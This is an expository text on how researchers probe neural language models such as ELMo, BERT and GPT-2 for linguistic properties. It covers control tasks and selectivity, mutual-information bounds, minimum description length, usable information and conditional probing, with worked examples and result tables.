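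A researcher assigns the control tags at random after the network has been trained, so the network cannot have learned them. The probe has to learn each word's tag from its own training examples, and it can only guess the tags of words it has not seen. The highest possible control accuracy is therefore the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training set, plus a few correct guesses.

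If researchers put all occurrences of each word in either the training set or the test set, every test word is new and control accuracy falls to chance for any probe. This split prevents the probe from relying on memorised words, so selectivity adds nothing. But it works badly for part of speech, because classes such as articles contain only a handful of words. Control tasks are most useful when the same words have to appear in both sets.

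Hewitt and Liang applied the method to ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two LSTM layers. These are their results for the first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the 1,000-unit probe can also memorise a random tag for nearly every word, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task. Most of the larger probe's capacity was therefore unnecessary for tagging but helped it memorise. The linear probe was the most selective of the three, although it also memorised many of the random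 tags.

The control score measures how much the probe can memorise when it can succeed only by memorising. The probe need not memorise when an easier solution is available, so a selectivity of 26.0 doesn't mean that only 26 of the 97.2 points are genuine.

Hewitt and Liang also looked for ways to make probes more selective. Training on fewer sentences helped with part of speech, and so did penalising large weights by the right amount. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it did not reliably help. At one common setting, it lowered the selectivity of the 1,000-unit probe from 4.5 to 4.1.

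#### A control task for dependency edges

In dependency edge prediction, the probe must identify the word that a given word depends on. Random tags don't fit this task, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "committee" is assigned the third rule, its correct answer in "The committee rejected the proposal" is "proposal".

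A bilinear probe replaced the linear one. It multiplies pairs of activations, one from each of two words, and computes a weighted sum of the products.

| Probe | Real edges | Random rules | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 |

The paper's text reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the bilinear probe, but its table lists that figure for a version trained with dropout.

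The probe with one hidden layer learned arbitrary rules slightly better than real syntax. This raises concern about its capacity, but it doesn't show that the probe got its 92.3% by memorising words. Remembering something about "committee" is not enough to identify which word it depends on in a new sentence. The control is also easier in one respect, since each word has only three possible rules, whereas part of speech has 45 possible tags. Selectivity is therefore useful for comparing probes on the same task, but a score of 6.6 on dependency edges is not directly comparable with 26.0 on part of speech.

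### How selectivity reorders ELMo's layers

Several earlier studies had found that probes predict part of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same, but the second layer had higher selectivity. They also tested a third network with random LSTM layers but word vectors from the trained ELMo. The control scores in the table below are derived from the other two columns.

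| Representation (linear probe) | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on the second, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses a word's identity as a clue to its part of speech. If so, the first layer's small lead in accuracy is poor evidence that it represents part of speech better.

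However, the result doesn't establish that the second layer is better either. Its selectivity is higher only because its control score is lower, meaning the probe was worse at memorising arbitrary tags from that layer. This can happen when a layer loses information about which word is present, even if it gains none about grammar.

The untrained network shows why a researcher needs both checks. With a probe that had one hidden layer, the untrained network scored 97.1% and ELMo's second layer scored 97.0%, so accuracy alone would suggest that the second layer had learned nothing about part of speech. Selectivity, however, was 1.6 for the untrained network and 8.8 for the second layer. But the linear probe had a selectivity of 20.6 on the untrained network, so even a large positive value does not show that a layer learned the property. ELMo builds its word vectors from spelling, and real tags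 follow regularities such as the ending "-ing", while random tags do not. A linear probe can therefore do much better on real tags even when the layers above the word vectors have random weights.

With a bilinear probe on dependency edges, the two ELMo layers had nearly the same selectivity, 6.7 and 6.2, while the untrained network had −4.3. The untrained network's accuracy was also well below that of the ELMo layers, at 79.9% compared with 89.7% and 84.5%. On this task, accuracy alone was enough to show that training had made a difference.

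### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that control tasks are too unlike language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. A lookup table with no learned parameters therefore solves the task as well as anything can, by returning the tag the word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Choosing probes for high selectivity then means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues ask why memorising should count against a probe, since people who know a language have memorised its words.

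The lookup table objection is weaker than it sounds, because a lookup table receives the words themselves, whereas a probe receives vectors and has to recover the word from them with a limited number of weights. ELMo's linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so it memorised them much less well than the 1,000-unit probe, and the control task is meant to measure this difference. A speaker's vocabulary is part of what the speaker knows, but a probe that memorises tags from its training examples stores them in its own weights, and the researcher wanted to know about the network.

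Pimentel and colleagues object more fundamentally that extracting information and learning the task are the same thing. To estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property, they recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex, because a weak probe gives an underestimate. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about its syntax as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would reveal facts about language rather than about BERT.

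The proof undermines the use of powerful probes to learn about a network at least as much as it undermines control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that if the total information is known in advance, the remaining question is how easy it is to extract. They write that ease of extraction is hard to define and involves more than the number of layers in a probe. Selectivity is one rough way to assess it. It can help a researcher notice that a probe was powerful enough to succeed without much help from the network, though it does not measure the information in a representation.

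#### Does the control score belong to the probe?

The later study *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) questioned whether control accuracy measures the probe at all. It compared two ordinary probes of the language model GPT-2 with a method that has no separate probe. In this method, the researchers gave GPT-2 a sentence followed by one of its words, and GPT-2 predicted a symbol that stood for the word's tag. They kept GPT-2's weights frozen but trained 200 vectors, called a prefix, that came before the text. They then repeated the whole comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

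| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Probe with hidden units | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Logistic regression | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The two checks give conflicting results for prompting. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, 19.8, which suggests that it memorises the most. But on the random network its accuracy is barely above the 12.6% achieved by always giving the most common tag, which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. For all three methods, control accuracy also falls when GPT-2's weights are random. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe.

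A probe's score on random tags, the control score, depends on the representation as well as the probe. In the ELMo results, the same linear probe scored 75.7%, 71.2% and 65.2% on random tags with three different representations. GPT-2 cannot have contained the random tags, but a trained network can make each word easier to recognise, which helps the probe learn an arbitrary tag for it. The control score therefore measures how easily a given probe can memorise from a given representation. Comparing two probes on the same layer is fairly safe, while comparing layers or networks mixes the probe's capacity with the ease of recognising words.

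On the trained network, prompting got 74.5% of arbitrary tags right, and it could have learned those tags only from its training examples, so the results also do not show that prompting learns little. The prefix works through GPT-2's own layers, so it can use them to memorise tags when they are trained but not when they are random. A low score on a random network is therefore weaker evidence that the method learns little by itself for prompting than for an external probe.

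### Fitting the control to the likely shortcut

Giving each word a random tag tests for one shortcut, recognising the word, and does not suit every property. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a part-of-speech control for six languages, including Swahili, Hausa and isiXhosa, and applied it to seven models. Selectivity was positive at every layer for all the languages except Igbo. It was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and peaked in the deeper ones. Aduah and Meyer interpret this pattern as showing where the models encode part of speech. The ELMo results are a reason for some caution, because part of the rise could come from words becoming harder to recognise in later layers.

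Aduah and Meyer also probed for news topics and named entities. A topic belongs to a whole article, so there is no label to randomise word by word. A named entity such as "Cape Town" can cover several words, and it isn't obvious how to extend the random labels to it. They therefore used untrained networks as the baseline for both tasks. For Luganda, some layers of the trained models predicted the topic less accurately than this baseline.

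Controls are also needed for other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason step by step about a question and saved the activations at every token. They then copied each saved vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They used a linear probe to predict from the vector alone whether copying it would lead to a correct answer. The probe's average AUC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for LLaMA and 0.80 for Qwen.

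The obvious shortcut is the token's position. Copies from some parts of the reasoning succeed more often than copies from others, so a probe could work out how far into the text a vector comes from and predict the usual success rate at that point. Mehrafarin and Konstas made two sets of control labels to test this:

- In the first, all vectors from the same position get the same random label, so a probe can succeed only by recovering the position. The control probes had an average AUC of 0.62 for LLaMA and 0.60 for Qwen.
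- In the second, the researchers shuffle the real labels among vectors from the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer match the questions. The control probes had an average AUC of 0.55 for LLaMA and 0.53 for Qwen.

The second control is the more direct test because it preserves the real relationship between position and success. All 50 probes, one for each task and model, beat it. The average margins were 0.28 and 0.26, so position explains only a small part of the result. The weakest probe was Qwen's on a task about judging causes. Its AUC was 0.52, close to chance, and it scored below the first control.

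The same approach would work for social properties. A researcher could assign each writer a random age group and label all of that writer's posts with it. If the same writers appear in the training and test sets, a high control score would show that the probe can recognise individuals. If the sets are split by writer, the control score should be at chance, and a higher score would suggest a leak between them.

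### A linear probe can succeed on a random network

Many researchers prefer linear probes because large probes memorise easily. They often justify this choice with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 612 papers that had used the term by December 2025, and found that a substantial share of this work assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools, including probes.

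Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a successful linear probe is weak evidence of a linear representation. They start with random features, where each unit of a random network computes a wave of the input with a random frequency and starting point. Any one wave is useless for predicting a given property, but a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the waves, and with enough waves such a sum can approximate almost any smooth function.

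The proof treats the units as a random sample. Suppose that a property z of the input x equals an average over all possible random features ψ, each with a suitable weight β:

z(x) = E[β(ω) ψ_ω(x)]

Here ω stands for the random parameters of one unit, and E for the average over all their possible values. A network with d random units supplies d of these features. Like any sample average, their weighted average comes closer to the true value as d grows, and its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. K is the largest activation a unit can have, and R is larger for functions that are harder to build from these features. For k properties, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

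d ≥ kK²R² / (εδ)

With one property, K = 1, R = 2, an acceptable error of 0.01 and a 5% risk of exceeding it, the formula gives 4 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 8,000 units. This number is sufficient but may be far more than necessary.

The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, and a probe still has to learn them from a limited number of examples. R may also be enormous for a property that depends on sentence structure. Logistic regression predicted part of speech with 89.6% accuracy from the trained GPT-2 but only 38.8% from the random one, so real random networks are often far from the theoretical limit. A linear probe's success is therefore still informative when the same probe fails on an untrained network of the same design.

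#### Predicting the activations from the properties

Kutluozen and colleagues propose several further tests, including one called reverse predictivity. An ordinary probe predicts the properties from the activations. Reverse predictivity turns this around and measures how well a linear function of the properties predicts the activations:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖f(x) − Wz(x) − μ‖² / E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the vector of activations, z(x) holds the properties, and W and μ are the best-fitting weights and constants. The fraction is the share of the variation in the activations that the properties leave unexplained. The whole expression equals 1 when the properties explain all of the variation and 0 when they explain none.

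Suppose one unit of a network holds a property exactly and nine others vary just as much for unrelated reasons. A linear probe can predict the property perfectly from the first unit, so its forward R² is 1. But the property accounts for only one tenth of the variation in the activations, so the reverse R² is 0.1.

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two properties, both random numbers between −1 and 1. They passed each pair of numbers through 256 fixed random waves and gave the result to a small network, which never received the numbers themselves. One version of the network kept its random weights. Others learned to output the two numbers, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With 1,024 hidden units, the results were as follows:

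| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Forward scores do not distinguish the networks, since even the random network scored close to 1 at a width of about 100 units. The reverse scores show that the two numbers account for almost all the variation in the network trained with weight decay, but only about a fifth in the random one. Training without weight decay produced a lower reverse score than training with it. The researchers attribute this to the weight decay penalty, which discourages a network from storing a property as a small variation and magnifying it with large output weights.

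Their tests on pre-trained networks all used vision models. One test used computer-drawn scenes in which the positions of four people and two animals were known. A linear probe on the model DINOv3 predicted the positions with a forward R² of 0.88. For an untrained copy, the forward R² was 0.33, or 0.66 when the researchers tuned the probe's penalty. The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained one. Training therefore gave the positions a much larger share of the variation in the representation, but most of that variation still came from something else.

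The comparison was less clear on two standard sets of simple images, where the trained models gave better forward predictions than their untrained copies but had a lower reverse R². The untrained activations varied in only a few directions, which makes a high reverse R² easier to reach. Kutluozen and colleagues recommend comparing each reverse R² with its ceiling, which is the share of the variation in activations that lies in the strongest directions, counting as many directions as there are independent properties.

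They also describe their tests as necessary conditions only, so a low score rules out the claim that the chosen properties linearly dominate the representation, but a high score does not prove it. Most studies of grammar don't need to claim that a property dominates. For a single property such as grammatical number, the reverse R² cannot exceed the share of variation in the strongest direction. A language model's activations also carry information about the word, the topic and much else, so number could have a very low reverse score even in a network that relies on it to choose the right verb.

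## Measuring probe results in bits

Selectivity is the difference between two accuracies, and accuracy measures only whether the probe's first choice was right. Researchers use information theory to measure more finely, in bits, how much uncertainty about a property remains after the probe receives the representation. Measuring in bits led to a dispute about whether probing can reveal anything about a network at all, and then to several ways of measuring how easily a probe can extract a property.

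### Entropy and cross-entropy

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a label before any evidence comes in. If a property T takes the value t with probability p(t), its entropy is

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where the sum runs over all the values. A label that is singular half the time and plural half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. If 90% of nouns were singular, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "singular" would usually be right.

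Cross-entropy measures the uncertainty about the label that remains after the probe's prediction. It is the average of −log₂ of the probability the probe gives to the correct label, which is also the loss used to train a logistic probe. If a probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on every example, its cross-entropy is −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. If a baseline probe trained on simpler vectors gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on every example, its cross-entropy is 0.32 bits. Both probes are 100% accurate, but the first removes 0.17 bits more uncertainty.

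### A lower bound on mutual information

The mutual information between a property T and a representation R is

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R)

Here H(T|R) is the uncertainty that would remain for an ideal predictor, one that knew the true probability p of every label given every representation. Nobody has such a predictor, so researchers substitute a probe q. Pimentel and colleagues start from the relation between the probe's cross-entropy, H_q(T|R), and the ideal:

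H_q(T|R) = H(T|R) + KL(p‖q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over representations. It measures the extra loss, in bits, that occurs because the probe's probabilities differ from the true ones. Suppose a noun with a given representation has a 90% chance of being singular. A probe that assigns this outcome 90% loses 0.47 bits on average, the minimum possible from that representation. An overconfident probe that assigns it 99% loses 0.68 bits, so its KL divergence is 0.21 bits.

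The KL divergence is never negative, so a probe's cross-entropy is never lower than the true remaining uncertainty. It follows that

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

For the first probe in the balanced example, the bound is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 bits. The true mutual information is 1 bit, because the probe always gives the correct label the higher probability, and another probe could assign that label probability 1.

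Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound, so Pimentel and colleagues favour the best-performing probe, however complex it is. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks of varying depth and size and kept the one with the lowest loss on validation data. The bound holds for the true average loss, so an estimate from a small test set can exceed the mutual information by chance.

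The bound can also be far too low without any visible warning. *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi, 2026) tested three families of specialised mutual-information estimators on synthetic data whose mutual information was known. The data had 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions, matching the representations of two protein language models. All three families recovered too little information, although their estimates hardly changed between random seeds. When given the direction of the signal, an estimator recovered 98.7% and 93.3% of the correct value.

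### The sentence and its representation hold the same information

A network's activations hold at most as much information about T as the sentence S does, because no computation can add information (the data-processing inequality). Pimentel and colleagues prove that the activations hold exactly as much if the network is injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different activations.

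They assume that this is true of the language model BERT. The number of possible sentences is countable, whereas a vector of real numbers can take uncountably many values, so an exact coincidence would be extraordinary. If there are no coincidences, some function BERT⁻¹ recovers the sentence from its vectors. Applying the inequality twice gives

I(T;S) ≥ I(T;BERT(S)) ≥ I(T;BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T;S)

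The first step holds because BERT computes the vectors from the sentence, and the second because BERT⁻¹ computes the sentence from the vectors. The chain starts and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal.

This proof doesn't depend on what BERT learned, and it would apply equally to a scheme that gave every sentence its own serial number. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that, if probing means estimating mutual information, searching for syntax in BERT's vectors is "nonsensical", because the answer is known in advance.

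Later work gave the assumption stronger support for decoder-only transformers, the design of the GPT models but not of BERT. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that, after random initialisation and ordinary training, the probability that two different prompts share a last-token vector is zero. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same.

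Nikolaou and colleagues then recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, without error, from the activations of GPT-2 Small. Their algorithm works through the prompt from left to right. At each position, it runs the network on candidate tokens and keeps the one whose vector matches the stored vector. The activations therefore contained all the information needed to recover the prompts, but recovery took an average of 28 seconds per prompt and required a copy of the network and a search that a linear probe cannot carry out.

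Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearranged the same equations to defend the distinction between what a representation contains and what a probe learns:

H_q(T|R) = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL(p‖q)

A low loss can come from high mutual information or from a small KL divergence, and they interpret a small KL divergence as the probe having learned the task. If every layer holds the same information, as in the injectivity argument, the first two terms on the right are the same for every layer, and any difference in loss between layers comes entirely from the KL term. That difference reflects how close the probe came to the ideal predictor on each layer, and therefore how easily that probe could extract the property.

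### Control functions

Even if the total information is known in advance, researchers can ask how much of it comes from a word's context. Pimentel and colleagues do this with a control function, c, which replaces each of BERT's vectors with a fixed vector for the same word. They took the fixed vectors from fastText, a set of word embeddings that ignore context, and in a second comparison gave each word an arbitrary code of its own. The gain from context is

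G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

To estimate it, they trained the best probe they could on each kind of vector and subtracted one cross-entropy from the other. They did this with the multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages. These are four of the results for part of speech, in bits:

| Language | Entropy of the tags | Left by BERT | Left by fastText | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
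| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Czech | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |

English part-of-speech tags had a total entropy of 3.61 bits. The probe on BERT accounted for 3.38 bits, leaving 0.23, and the probe on fastText accounted for 3.22, so most of the information about a word's part of speech is in the word itself. BERT's gain of 0.16 bits over fastText is 4.4% of the total entropy. The gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages and was largest in Korean.

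The negative gains are impossible in theory, because BERT's vectors identify the word and so contain all the information in fastText's. They arose because the probes on BERT fell further short of the ideal predictor than the probes on fastText did. The experiment was designed to measure total information, but its results also depended on how easily the probes could extract it.

Dependency labels depend more on context, and BERT's gain over fastText was positive in all eleven languages. The gain was largest in English, where fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45. Pimentel and colleagues report this as 12% more information, because the difference of 0.55 bits is 12% of the total entropy of 4.48 bits. It is also 55% of the uncertainty that fastText left. By this measure, BERT removed 41% of the remaining uncertainty about English parts of speech. The second measure is better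 for judging what context adds, because it excludes what the word alone reveals.

Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control functions and control tasks are nearly equivalent, since the errors of the two methods take almost the same mathematical form when both use cross-entropy. But when they ranked more than 10,000 probe settings by selectivity and by gain, the two rankings correlated only weakly, at 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They call this high agreement, because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single method correlated about as weakly. With correlations this low, however, the two methods will often favour different probes.

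### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one needs a hundred examples to learn a rule and the other needs a million. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a score that also reflects this difference. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations x₁ to xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁ to yₙ, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

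Without a probe, Alice needs log₂ K bits to send each label, where K is the number of classes. If Bob had the same trained probe, she could use short codes for the labels to which the probe gives high probability, and the labels would take −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ) bits in total, which is the probe's summed cross-entropy. But Bob does not have the trained probe, so Alice's message must also convey it, directly or indirectly. The length of this full message is the description length, and there are two main ways to compute it.

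The variational code includes the probe's weights in the message:

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ|xᵢ)]

Alice and Bob agree beforehand on α, a distribution of plausible weights. Training then produces β, a distribution over the weights θ that work well on the data. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe, and the second is the average number needed to send the labels. A weight takes fewer bits to send if it can vary without hurting the probe's predictions. Voita and Titov chose an α that favours removing units from the probe, so training also shrinks it.

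With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's design, its random starting weights and its training procedure. She sends a first small block of labels at full cost. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to encode the next. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the blocks end at positions t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, and θᵢ denotes the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the codelength is

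L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1. Take eight balanced singular–plural labels in blocks of two, two and four. The first two cost 1 bit each. Suppose the probe trained on them gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.7, which costs 0.51 bits per label, and the retrained probe gives 0.9 in the third block, or 0.15 bits per label. The total is 2 + 1.03 + 0.61 = 3.64 bits instead of 8. A probe that learned the rule only after seeing all eight labels would save nothing, however accurate it was in the end.

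Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, and the control task gave each word a random tag. The codelengths below come from the online code and are in kilobits (thousands of bits).

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Codelength, real tags | Codelength, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
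| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| First layer | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On the first layer, the probe's accuracies for the real and random tags are less than six points apart, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. With 45 possible tags and about 950,000 training words, sending the labels without a probe would take about 5.2 million bits. With the probe, the real tags took roughly 0.10 bits per word and the random ones 0.54. The variational code gave similar lengths, 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. It also reduced the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

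Accuracy and codelength differ most sharply on the word vectors. The probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because a word's random tag is the same in every context, while its real tag sometimes changes. The real tags still had the shorter code, because the probe could learn general regularities from early examples but could learn a word's random tag only from an example of that word. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the real tags had the shorter code in all ten.

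Even with bits in place of accuracy, the ranking of ELMo's layers for part of speech depends on whether researchers subtract a control. The real tags have a shorter code on the first layer. If researchers subtracted the real codelength from the control codelength, the second layer would rank higher, with a difference of 602 kilobits against 419 for the first. Selectivity, the accuracy-based measure, was also higher on the second layer.

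A comparison with untrained layers needs similar care. In another experiment, the online code for part of speech took 462 kilobits with ELMo's word vectors alone, 294 with random layers on top, and 192 with trained layers. Training clearly helped, but 168 of the 270 kilobits saved with trained layers were also saved with random ones.

Voita and Titov subtract the final probe's cross-entropy on the labels from the online codelength of the same labels, and treat the difference as the number of bits needed to describe the probe. This was an intuition until Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved, in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, that the difference is on average at least as large as the description length of the trained weights. Their proof covers models that fit their training labels almost perfectly, which a linear probe often does not.

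Both codes depend on choices the researcher makes. The variational code depends on α, the distribution agreed beforehand. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the online code has no explicit penalty for complexity and depends instead on the learning algorithm. Changing the optimiser or the block sizes can change the result.

### Usable information

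Mutual information places no limit on the work needed to extract a property. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, add such a limit to the definition. The researcher first chooses a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

H_V(T|R) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[R](T)]

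Here f[R](T) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct label after receiving R, and "inf" means the lowest value that the family can reach or approach. The usable information, or V-information, is

I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T|R)

where H_V(T) is the lowest loss for members of the family that receive no representation. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a suitable family of linear predictors for a numerical property, it becomes R² multiplied by the property's variance.

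Xu and colleagues use encryption to illustrate the difference between mutual information and usable information. An encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computation could break the code. But a practical language classifier can extract a lot of information about the label from the plain text and almost none from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore creates usable information, whereas under the data-processing inequality no processing can increase mutual information.

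The same thing happens when two units encode number in a way no linear probe can detect, with singular nouns at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and plural nouns at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four points are equally common, the mutual information with number is 1 bit and the linear usable information is 0. If the next layer computes the absolute value of the sum of the two activations, the linear usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays the same.

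*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to answer Pimentel and colleagues. An encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, but the decrypted version is more useful because some of the processing needed to find the topic has already been done. BERT may process a sentence in a comparable way. Hewitt and colleagues accept the proof that BERT's vectors contain no more information than the text, and conclude from it that estimating mutual information was never the purpose of probing.

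This reply is convincing, though it makes the result depend on V. If a linear probe leaves 0.15 bits of uncertainty about a balanced binary label, both theories give a figure of 0.85 bits. For mutual information, that figure is a lower bound that a better probe might raise, while for usable information it estimates how much linear probes can extract. A probe with a hidden layer would measure a different quantity. The choice of probe family therefore becomes part of the hypothesis, and the researcher needs a reason for it, such as the fact that the network's next layer also begins with weighted sums.

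Restricting the family also makes the estimate more reliable. Xu and colleagues prove that if the predictors' log-probabilities are bounded and the family is not too complex, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. Quadrupling the data then halves the error bound.

### Conditional probing

Researchers often compare a layer with a baseline B, such as the network's word vectors, by training one probe on each and subtracting the baseline's score from the layer's. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this penalises a layer for lacking information the baseline has. Suppose the part-of-speech tags carry 3.6 bits, the word vectors supply 3.2 of them, and a layer supplies only the other 0.4, which depend on context. The subtraction gives 0.4 − 3.2 = −2.8 bits, which wrongly suggests that the layer adds nothing to the word vectors.

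Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the word vector joined to the layer's vector, and the other receives the word vector joined to a string of zeros. The difference between their losses estimates

I_V(R → T | B) = H_V(T|B) − H_V(T|B, R)

In the example, the probe with both vectors accounts for 3.6 bits and the probe with only the word vector accounts for 3.2, so the layer's measured contribution is 0.4 bits.

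The two methods would give the same answer for mutual information, since an injective layer keeps all the information in the word vectors. They can differ for a linear probe, because the layer may determine the word even when no weighted sum of its units recovers it. This difference is relevant to Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that ELMo's first layer scores higher on part of speech because words are easier to recognise there.

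Hewitt and colleagues tested this with linear probes on English text. These are the results for ELMo, in bits:

| Property | Subtraction, first layer | Subtraction, second layer | Conditional, first layer | Conditional, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
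| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, the gap between the layers fell from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. Much of the first layer's advantage therefore came from information that the word vectors already supplied. The first layer still has a small lead, so the result does not support the opposite ranking suggested by selectivity.

The change was clearer in RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its word vectors. Simple subtraction showed part-of-speech information declining in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the information not available from the word vectors persisted much deeper. Conditional probing also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it did not change the patterns for named entities and sentiment.

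Conditional scores still depend on the data. In one of Garg's experiments, the gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the test data changed, but the most that any layer could have added fell by about the same amount, from 0.62 to 0.33. A lower conditional score therefore does not by itself show that the representation got worse.

### Complexity curves and learning curves

A researcher can report results for many families of probes instead of choosing one. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) plot each probe's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is on the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. They summarise a representation by the area under its frontier within a fixed range of complexity, which they call the Pareto hypervolume. For linear probes, they measure complexity by the rank or overall size of the table of weights. For larger probes,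 they shuffle the labels and use the probe's accuracy on the training data to measure how many it can memorise.

They argue that choosing a probe only for its accuracy or only for its simplicity gives misleading results. Choosing the most accurate probe brings back the problem that every injective representation contains the same information. Very simple probes can use little more than a word's identity, so they favour one-hot vectors, which identify each word with a separate code but contain no grammar.

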